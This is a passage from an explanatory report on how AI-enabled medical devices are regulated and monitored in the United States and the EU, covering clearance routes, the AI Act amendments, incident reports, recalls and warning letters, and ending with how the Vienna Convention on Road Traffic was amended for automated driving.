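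Changes are also harder to control. If the start-up builds a report-writing feature on another company's language model, that company may update the model without asking. The start-up's test results would then apply to a version the device no longer uses. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the agency asks about such updates, and suggests retesting a modified device on the same benchmarks, possibly under a change control plan. Model developers could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their models. If a supplier refused, the device maker would have little information about the model to give reviewers.

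The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctor associations, which are more concerned about blame, want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools.

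### Criticisms of the evidence

Critics have long objected to clearing devices by comparison with older ones. In 2025 the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 per cent of the 1,247 AI devices then on the list had come through the 510(k) route. The older device, called the predicate, may also have reached the market by comparison with an earlier one. If the FDA accepted each new stroke product whose sensitivity was within two percentage points of its predecessor's, sensitivity could fall from 90 to 80 per cent over five generations. The special controls partly address this by requiring each maker to publish its own accuracy figures, but they protect patients from this drift only if reviewers also hold every product to a fixed minimum.

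The other main complaint is that few makers run prospective trials, in which doctors use the software on new patients. Tests on stored scans can show that a network finds blockages, but not that patients get treatment sooner. A randomised trial of stroke-alert software at four hospitals in the Houston area, published in *JAMA Neurology* in 2023, found that clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner after patients arrived. This benefit is much smaller than the 52 minutes in ContaCT's application, but that figure measured how much sooner a specialist was notified. The specialist still has to wait for the operating team and the room.

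The FDA has responded to such criticism by saying that the listed devices met its requirements, which include "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", according to a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. But critics mostly argue that the requirements are too weak, not that the agency failed to apply them. Manufacturers have a better reply for software like the start-up's. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, and the company would have replaced the network several times before a two-year trial produced results. This reply is weaker for software whose output doctors act on directly. For that software, a prospective trial, or at least monitoring that catches errors before they lead to injuries and recalls, seems worth the delay.

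## Meeting device law and the AI Act together in the European Union

The start-up with the stroke software deals with one agency in the United States, but in the European Union it has to satisfy two laws and pay a private company to check its product. The EU kept its separate laws for medical devices, toys, lifts and other products, and in 2024 added the AI Act, a general law for AI in all of them.

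Legislators defended this choice in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, writing that the Act complements product laws without duplicating them because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on a model. Writing the rules once also saved them from having to amend some twenty product laws. But a company may have to prove similar things under both the AI Act and a product law, and medical device makers have lobbied hard against the arrangement.

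### Which class the software falls into

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that supports clinicians, so a program that recommends treatments based on a doctor's notes is normally a device in Europe.

Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb instead if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Some monitoring software is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I.

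Read literally, Rule 11 puts almost all stroke software in class III, because a wrong decision about a stroke can kill. Under less strict guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. Software that flags an urgent case can therefore be in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis. The guidance, which the Commission reissued in June 2025 according to Sobande (2025), isn't binding, so the assessor may disagree with the start-up about the class.

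| Software | Likely class | Outside assessment | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives scans without analysing them | Not a device | None | No |
| Measures liver fat for a routine check-up | IIa | Company audit and a sample of its product files | Yes |
| Alerts a specialist to a suspected stroke | IIb | Company audit and a larger sample of files | Yes |
| Diagnoses a stroke for doctors choosing a treatment | III | Company audit and the file of this product | Yes |

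### What a notified body does

The private company that checks the product is a notified body, which a national authority designates and supervises. The start-up chooses one and pays its fees. The notified body audits the start-up's quality system, its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It also examines technical files, which must include a clinical evaluation, where the manufacturer uses clinical data to argue that the device works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

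If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years. The start-up can then put the CE mark on its software and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body audits the start-up at least once a year and must approve significant changes. The AI Act lets the maker of a system that keeps learning settle some changes in advance, much like an American predetermined change control plan, but the Medical Device Regulation has no express equivalent.

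### When AI in a product is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes AI high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need an outside assessment before sale. The stroke software is itself a device and must be assessed by a notified body, so it is high-risk. Class I software generally isn't high-risk under this test, because its maker can certify it without a notified body.

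The test treats all device classes that need a notified body alike. The AI Act imposes the same duties for the liver program as for software that diagnoses strokes, although device law puts them two classes apart. High-risk status also doesn't change a product's device class, as OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) points out.

AI inside a larger machine is harder to classify. The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. They exclude AI that a product uses only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes. In a CT scanner, a network that limits the X-ray dose would be a safety component, while one that predicts when the machine needs servicing usually would not. A network that sharpens images so that scans take less time should also count if it can erase a small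 bleed from the picture, because that failure endangers patients, even though the network's purpose is to save time. The law firm Paul, Weiss draws a similar conclusion from Commission guidance, under which realistic failures matter as well as the stated purpose.

The stroke alert may also be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The software exists to get some patients to a specialist sooner, which is close to the ordinary meaning of triage, though the start-up could argue that it only sorts scans and that doctors still decide which patients come first. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, from the Portuguese technology institute IPN, also notes that Annex III may include some medical devices. Under the 2026 amendments, a product that falls under both annexes goes through the device procedure. The amendments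 don't specify which annex's starting date applies to it, so a cautious company would plan for the Annex III date, which is eight months earlier.

### Which duties are new

In June 2025 the MDCG and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance on how the two laws fit together, *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025). According to a summary by GMP Publishing, manufacturers can use the same quality system, technical file and monitoring after sale for both laws, as long as they comply fully with each. A separate publication also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), from the certification and consulting organisation NSF, lists data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring as areas where the AI Act adds requirements. A company can therefore run one monitoring system for both laws, but has to check more things with it.

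| Subject | Under device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduce risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Performance | Clinical evaluation, reliability, IT security | Declared accuracy figures, and defences against attacks such as poisoned training data |
| Training data | No detailed rules | Representative data, records of their origin, checks for bias |
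| Records of use | No general duty to log each use | Automatic logs, which the company keeps for at least six months if it controls them |
| Human oversight | Safe, usable design | Users must be able to understand the system's limits and override it |
| Quality system and technical file | Both compulsory | Extra content in the same documents |
| Monitoring after sale | Compulsory | Checks that the system still complies with the AI Act |
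| Hospitals using the product | Few direct duties | Competent staff to oversee the system, suitable input data, logs |

The AI Act's largest addition to device law is its rules on data. Suppose the start-up trained its network on scans from three Texas hospitals and wants to sell it in Finland. Device law requires it to show that the software works for its intended patients. The AI Act also requires it to document where the training scans came from and how people labelled them, and to show that they are representative enough. If it suspects that the network misses more blockages in one ethnic group, Article 4a, added in 2026, lets it use data on patients' ethnic origin to check. It may do this only if other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the data on ethnic origin afterwards.

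The Act also gives the notified body far more access to the software than any weapons inspector has. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. If the training data don't meet the Act's standard, the company has to retrain the network before it applies again.

The AI Act sets requirements for accuracy and robustness but doesn't use the term "clinical evaluation", according to *AI Medical Devices* from COMPAMED, a trade fair for device suppliers. The clinical evaluation required by device law therefore remains the main check on whether the software helps patients.

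### The two parts of Annex I

Annex I lists product laws in two parts. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, and the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in these products. Section B includes the laws on cars, trains and aircraft. AI in those products can still be high-risk, but the Act's main duties apply to their makers only through each product's own law, once the Commission has written rules for that sector.

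Under Section A, the start-up's duties begin on a fixed date even if nobody amends device law. Under Section B, the content and timing of those duties would depend on later rules. Those rules could fit medical software better, because specialists would write them for one sector, but they could also be weaker or arrive late.

### The dispute over medical devices

In November 2025 the Commission presented a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU rules on AI, data and cybersecurity. It put the changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In December the Commission proposed a reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the move a "disruptive shift". The AI omnibus and the device reform advanced at different speeds, and whether to move devices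 to Section B came up in the negotiations on both.

Manufacturers supported the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry association MedTech Europe gives the example of a company whose AI software helps pathologists detect cancer. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check, because the company must already prove the software's clinical validity and monitor it after sale. Any extra cost would be hardest on small firms. The European Commission estimates that small and medium-sized companies make up about 90 per cent of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology firms.

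The argument about a separate procedure is weak because Article 43(3) of the AI Act puts the AI requirements into the existing device assessment. The industry has a better case on practical problems, since the legislators themselves acknowledged that late technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, opposed the move. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), it warns that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. Its warning is strongest where device law has no equivalent rule, as with training data and logs. Whether copying the requirements would be enough depends on how complete the copy is and whether it comes with a deadline.

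On 26 March 2026 a large majority in the European Parliament voted for a text that removed Section A and moved its product laws to Section B. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network welcomed the move for devices but expected a "disorderly transition". The Council, which represents the member governments, wanted medical devices to stay under both laws. The Council's position prevailed, as MedTech Europe acknowledged. Parliament gave final approval to the compromise in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

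Medical devices therefore remain in Section A. As a concession, the compromise's new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit specific AI Act duties where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The risk management duties are an obvious candidate, at least for risks to health, but the duties on training data should remain because device law has no equivalent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That is a fair description of the amendments so far, but Article 2(13) could make a real difference if the Commission uses it widely.

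### The dates now in force

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change in the full text of the Act. Earlier guides, including many summaries of the 2025 joint guidance, give an outdated starting date of 2 August 2027 for medical devices.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on complying with both laws without duplication |
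| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the rules limiting duplicate duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices and other Annex I products |

If the start-up sells its software in the EU before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This grace period gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. The amendments don't specify whether retraining on 20,000 more scans is a significant change.

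Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not changed. Many European hospitals are public bodies, but it is unclear whether they count as public authorities under this rule. The high-risk duties on medical devices haven't started, so nobody has yet been held to account for breaching them. Once they start, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two limits applies.

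### Machinery and toys

The 2026 amendments moved the Machinery Regulation of 2023 to Section B, the change that device makers wanted for their own rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to the regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality systems and monitoring. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the regulation as the main framework now for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

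According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the protection has moved to another law. The deadline and the list of requirements answer much of Health Action International's objection, at least for machines. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's main duties won't apply to AI in machines in the meantime.

Toys remain in Section A and also have a new product law, the Toy Safety Regulation of 2025. It applies from August 2030 and requires manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. A doll with a built-in chatbot therefore comes under both this regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if the chatbot is a safety component and the doll needs an outside assessment, which many toys don't. The chatbot could be a safety component if a wrong answer might lead a child to do something dangerous.

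### The device reform still under negotiation

The Commission's December 2025 proposal could still move medical devices to Section B. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

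Notified bodies object to both versions. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned after the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* makes a similar complaint about the Council's position. It proposes lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers that have proved their quality, while keeping the general requirements. The association's members have a financial interest in keeping assessments, but Health Action International, which has no such interest, also opposes the exemption.

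The reform could also take software out of the high-risk category without moving devices to Section B. RAPS reports that the Commission wants to change Rule 11 so that software with little effect on patients isn't put in too high a class. If the liver program dropped to class I, it would no longer need a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

The start-up therefore can't know in December 2026 which law will set its AI duties in August 2028. It can still record where its training scans came from and who labelled them, because this information would be useful under either law and hard to reconstruct later.

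## What happens when AI in a medical device fails

Suppose the American start-up's stroke software sends no alert for a patient with a blocked artery. The specialist learns of the scan an hour late, and the patient never recovers her speech. Federal rules require hospitals and manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report, usually within 30 days, a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains these rules and examines how well they work for AI.

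The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. It can then inspect the company and send a warning letter. The company can recall the software, which may only mean correcting it with an update, and the patient can sue. Any of these steps can happen without the others.

The missed clot may never be reported to the database, because a single miss isn't clearly a malfunction. Software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent is expected to miss one blockage in ten. Babic and colleagues make the same point about a program that gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. The error becomes visible only across many patients, for instance if the program gives 100 people an 80 per cent chance and only 30 of them have the disease.

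If a new scanner caused the software to miss about ten of a hospital's 50 blockages a month instead of five, each miss would still look like an expected one. The hospital would soon notice the change if it compared the alerts with the final diagnoses, because software that was still 90 per cent sensitive would miss ten or more in only about one month in 40. But the reporting rules cover single incidents and don't require this comparison.

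### What the incident reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may report more diligently, and nobody knows how often people used each device, so these counts don't show that the two products are the worst.

The reports also lack basic information. None gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general. The category assigned to a report can also mislead. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both the family had mentioned the death without connecting it to the glucose meter. One injury report concerned a heart analysis that wrongly found no problem, an error the company traced to a human analyst.

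Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 investigation, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8 per cent, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share of AI failures could be higher or lower, because a software fault may not involve the AI, and a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know what caused it.

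Harm is also uncommon in the reports. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices in which 16 per cent described actual harm. The review found no study that could estimate how often AI harms patients, because such an estimate requires knowing how many patients the devices served. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe, little used or poorly monitored.

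Companies often dispute the reports they receive. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, and that some of the others were data display problems. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

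### The TruDi navigation system

The best-documented dispute concerns TruDi, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold TruDi for about three years when it announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The company said the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates "the shortest, valid path between two points" that the surgeon chooses.

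Before AI was added to the TruDi surgical navigation system, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the agency later received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

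That is an increase from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. If TruDi had stayed equally reliable, surgeons would have had to use it about nine times as often to produce that increase. That is possible for a young product, especially since hospitals postponed many elective operations in 2020, but Reuters gives no usage figures. Publicity and lawsuits can also encourage reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The increase is a good reason to investigate the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries.

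It also matters which part of the software failed. TruDi tracked instruments for three years before it had machine learning, so a wrong position on the screen could come from the older tracking functions. The AI could still contribute by drawing a path too close to an artery or by mislabelling the anatomy around the instrument.

A recall in September 2023 provides better evidence about the software, though not about the AI. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a mismatch between the real position of the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, and its position on the screen. The possible consequences included damage to the skull base. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". The recall covered 141 systems, and Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with them until they had installed new software. The record doesn't mention AI, and either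 a badly trained network or a programmer entering the wrong curette length could have caused the mismatch.

The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Each had a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus, Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

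Both patients had the same surgeon, Marc Dean, a paid consultant to Acclarent, so a court would have to separate the effect of the software from the surgeon's decisions. Dean's lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment. Acclarent denies the allegations and argues that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence linked TruDi or its AI to any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

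The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. The FDA doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so outsiders can't tell whether it has investigated TruDi's AI.

The most direct test would be to run the data from the two operations through the software with and without the machine learning, and compare what the surgeon would have seen. Unlike an incident report, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the records needed for this test. But a protective order covers much of the evidence in these cases, so the public may never see it even if a jury does. Both suits were still in progress in February 2026.

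### What recalls show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3 per cent). They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one recall event, which gave 182 events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these.

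About 43 per cent of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices with a 510(k). But only about 3.4 per cent of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. At that ratio, if manufacturers recalled four in 100 validated devices, they would recall about ten in 100 of the others. The link may not be causal, since companies that test their products on clinical data may also be more careful in other ways. The odds ratio for publicly traded companies was higher, at 5.9. They made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of recall events. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

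*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, after a median of 458 days. It takes its recall data from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

| Device | Number | With a recall |
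|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the statistical model, combined devices had more than four times the estimated risk of standalone software. Missing information on studies was associated with a 39 per cent higher estimated risk, but this estimate was much less certain, and the uncertainty range included no increase.

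Many recalls of "AI devices" may concern parts of the machine other than the AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* finds that nearly a quarter of the FDA's list of AI devices consists of ultrasound machines, scanners and similar systems, where AI may only reduce noise or position the patient. Recalling such a scanner for a loose part would count as a recall of an AI device. Lee and colleagues counted 14 recall events for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones.

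Recall counts can also be too low. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and the 2026 review cites a finding that 44.9 per cent of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Most updates are probably routine, but a company could fix a dangerous fault through an update that no recall study counts. Updates can also introduce faults. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence* found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices, as happened with TruDi's curette.

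### Warning letters

A warning letter tells a company that the FDA thinks it has broken the law and asks for a written plan to fix the problem. If the company does too little, the FDA can seize products, ask a court for an injunction or seek civil penalties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only four warning letters had mentioned AI by April 2026, the fourth of them sent to a maker of homeopathic drugs. The count may miss letters that refer only to an algorithm.

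The Zio AT, a heart monitor made by iRhythm, is the clearest case of a company changing an algorithm without permission. FDA (2023) objected to several changes, including a 2019 adjustment to an algorithm, because iRhythm had not filed a new 510(k) for them. The agency warned that the algorithm changes could lead to missed or incorrect detection of abnormal rhythms, according to MedTech Dive. Many technical details in the published letter are blacked out, so readers can't see exactly what iRhythm changed. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA warning letter* says that the company also failed to report two patient deaths within 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023) notes that the letter neither directly restricted sales nor required iRhythm to withdraw any product.

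Other companies sold AI for uses that the FDA had not authorised. Exer Labs sold software called Exer Scan under an exemption for equipment that measures exercise. The company's website advertised it as a way to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of muscles, bones and joints) and to screen patients with Parkinson's disease. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) said these uses went beyond the exemption and asked the company to stop selling the product for them.

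The FDA's inspectors also found that Exer Labs had no procedures for controlling design changes or handling complaints. One customer had complained that a software update failed to install automatically, and the company changed the design in response without a formal process for corrections. A company that doesn't handle complaints properly is unlikely to send the FDA many incident reports, so a lack of reports would not show that its product is safe. The FDA planned another inspection to check the company's corrections.

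In August 2025 the FDA sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies after an inspection that March. The agency objected to the company's claims for its SeniorLife.AI mobile app, according to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025).

WHOOP trained a model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions to estimate blood pressure from a wristband, and told the FDA it would keep selling the feature without clearance. The FDA sent a warning letter in July 2025. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the agency dropped the matter in June 2026, after WHOOP had changed the product and the FDA had relaxed its policy on wellness devices. The decision covers only the modified version, so the FDA could reopen the matter after a later update.

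The letters to Exer Labs, SeniorLife and WHOOP concern what the companies claimed and whether they had permission, which the FDA can often establish from a website. None of the letters shows that an AI system gave a patient a wrong result. The FDA would need test data to show that an AI system performs badly.

### Fewer specialists at the FDA

Five current and former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices told Reuters that a unit that tested AI for medical imaging had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025 and lost about 15 in the Trump administration's job cuts. Another unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The scientists in the imaging unit had tried to "break" companies' models and checked whether performance declined over time, work that would help settle a dispute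 like the one over TruDi.

The health department replied that the FDA is still recruiting people with expertise in AI. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) points out that the agency moved quickly against WHOOP despite the cuts, sending its letter about two months after their first meeting. That speed is weak evidence about the agency's AI expertise, because the case depended on what a blood pressure reading means and the agency did not need to test the model. The FDA also still clears dozens of AI devices each quarter, but that number doesn't show whether reviewers catch fewer faults, and any faults they missed in 2025 might take a year or more to lead to recalls.

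### Europe

European device law requires manufacturers to publish a field safety notice when they correct a safety problem with a device. Ren and colleagues used software to collect these notices from regulators' websites in 18 countries, 16 of them in the EU. They found 179 notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list. Their search couldn't find AI devices sold only in Europe and left out 11 EU countries, so the real total is probably higher.

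Eight of the 16 devices with both European notices and American incident reports were recalled in the United States, compared with 2.7 per cent of the devices with neither. This is partly because the same fault can lead a company to publish a notice in Europe and start a recall in America. A hospital in either place would still benefit from checking records from the other.

The notices describe corrections by manufacturers and don't show whether an authority punished anyone. No European fine over the AI in a medical device is publicly known as of December 2026. Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for these devices, national authorities and notified bodies have to rely on device law.

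### Finding failures that nobody reports

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They also suggest labels that describe the patients whose data a company used to train and test its software. Quarterly updates would reveal problems that don't count as incidents, but with more than 1,600 devices on the list they could produce up to about 6,500 filings a year, and the FDA has lost many of the people best able to read them. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. That would put more of the burden on companies, but it could drive useful products from small firms off the market.

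Hospitals can also check the software themselves. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 British paper on software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, argues that incident reports are unlikely to be enough because people rarely report problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays. If the software reported 10,000 X-rays as normal in a year and was wrong about 100 of them, radiologists who re-read 500 at random would find about five errors and could estimate the total. Without that check, the hospital would probably learn only of errors in patients who came back ill and whose doctors checked the old X-ray.

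## Amending a treaty that assumes a human: road vehicles

The members of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic have amended it to accommodate automated vehicles, whereas no weapons treaty has been amended to accommodate AI. The convention sets common rules under which its more than 80 members admit each other's cars and drivers. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times.

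Suppose a company wants to run a driverless minibus between two towns. The minibus has no steering wheel, and some of its passengers are children. The convention clearly applies, because it defines a motor vehicle as any power-driven vehicle that normally carries people or goods by road. It is harder to find somebody or something that counts as the driver.

### Who can be a driver

The convention defines a driver as "any person who drives a motor vehicle" or who guides cattle along a road (Overheid.nl 2022, the Dutch government's legal database). The same article uses "natural or legal person" for a vehicle's owner but only "person" for its driver, which weakens any argument that the company operating the minibus is its driver. Article 8 also requires drivers to be physically and mentally fit to drive, which makes no sense for a company or a computer.

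*New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a law paper on the 1968 convention and its 1949 predecessor, sets out the strict reading, under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated vehicles have none. The best argument against this reading is that "driver", like "commerce" in the Costa Rican river case, is a generic word in a treaty of unlimited duration, so its meaning can change over time. The word could then cover a person who supervises a car without steering it, but applying it to software would mean ignoring the word "person" in the treaty's definition.

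Several governments adopted looser readings so that trials could begin. In 2016 the UN working party that looks after the convention accepted experiments in which a person, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, was ready and able to take control. In 2017 Germany changed its traffic law so that a person who switches on an automated driving function still counts as the driver while the system steers. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google in 2016 that it would treat the driving software as the "driver" under certain federal vehicle standards, which are domestic rules rather than a treaty.

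The remote-driver reading is reasonable, since the convention doesn't require the driver to sit in the vehicle. It works for a trial in which one engineer watches one minibus, but it is much less convincing for a commercial service in which one person watches 30, because that person can't control them all at once.

### The first amendment, for systems that help a driver

The requirement that drivers can always control their vehicles raised early questions about driver assistance systems, a much simpler technology that can, for example, brake or keep a car in its lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, records a proposal on the issue from the carmakers' association OICA.

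The resulting amendment took effect on 23 March 2016. It added a paragraph to Article 8 on systems that influence how a vehicle is driven. These systems are deemed compatible with the driver's duty of control if they comply with the international rules on vehicle construction, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

The amendment settled the legal position of lane-keeping systems but not of the minibus, because the treaty still required a driver. Drivers also still had to minimise activities other than driving, which seemed to rule out reading while the car drove itself. In 2017 the working party interpreted this duty as allowing drivers to do other things if they could still respond when the system prompted them to take over.

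### Article 34 bis

The second amendment took effect on 14 July 2022. It added definitions of automated driving and a new Article 34 bis, which the UK government (2021) published for Parliament. The requirement for a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that meets two conditions:

- The system complies with domestic technical regulations and any applicable international rules on vehicles.
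- It complies with domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate.

The drafters did not redefine "driver" to include software, so every other rule about drivers still refers to humans, and the requirement that a driver be mentally fit does not have to be applied to a computer. But many of the convention's duties, such as giving way or helping after an accident, are also addressed to drivers, so national law has to say who performs them for the minibus.

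The article also applies only in the territory of the state whose rules the system meets. If the minibus ran from Aachen in Germany to a town in Belgium, German approval would satisfy the convention only as far as the border.

### Regulation 157 and the driver who must take over

Both amendments refer to technical rules that governments negotiate elsewhere, mainly in the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Members of the forum's 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while members of its 1998 agreement write common rules without recognising approvals.

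The forum adopted Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, under the 1958 agreement in June 2020. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. According to Mondaq's *UN Regulation on Level 3 Lane Keeping System*, the driver must be belted into the driver's seat and available to take over. The system works only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, and a recorder must be operating. Germany granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval in December 2021.

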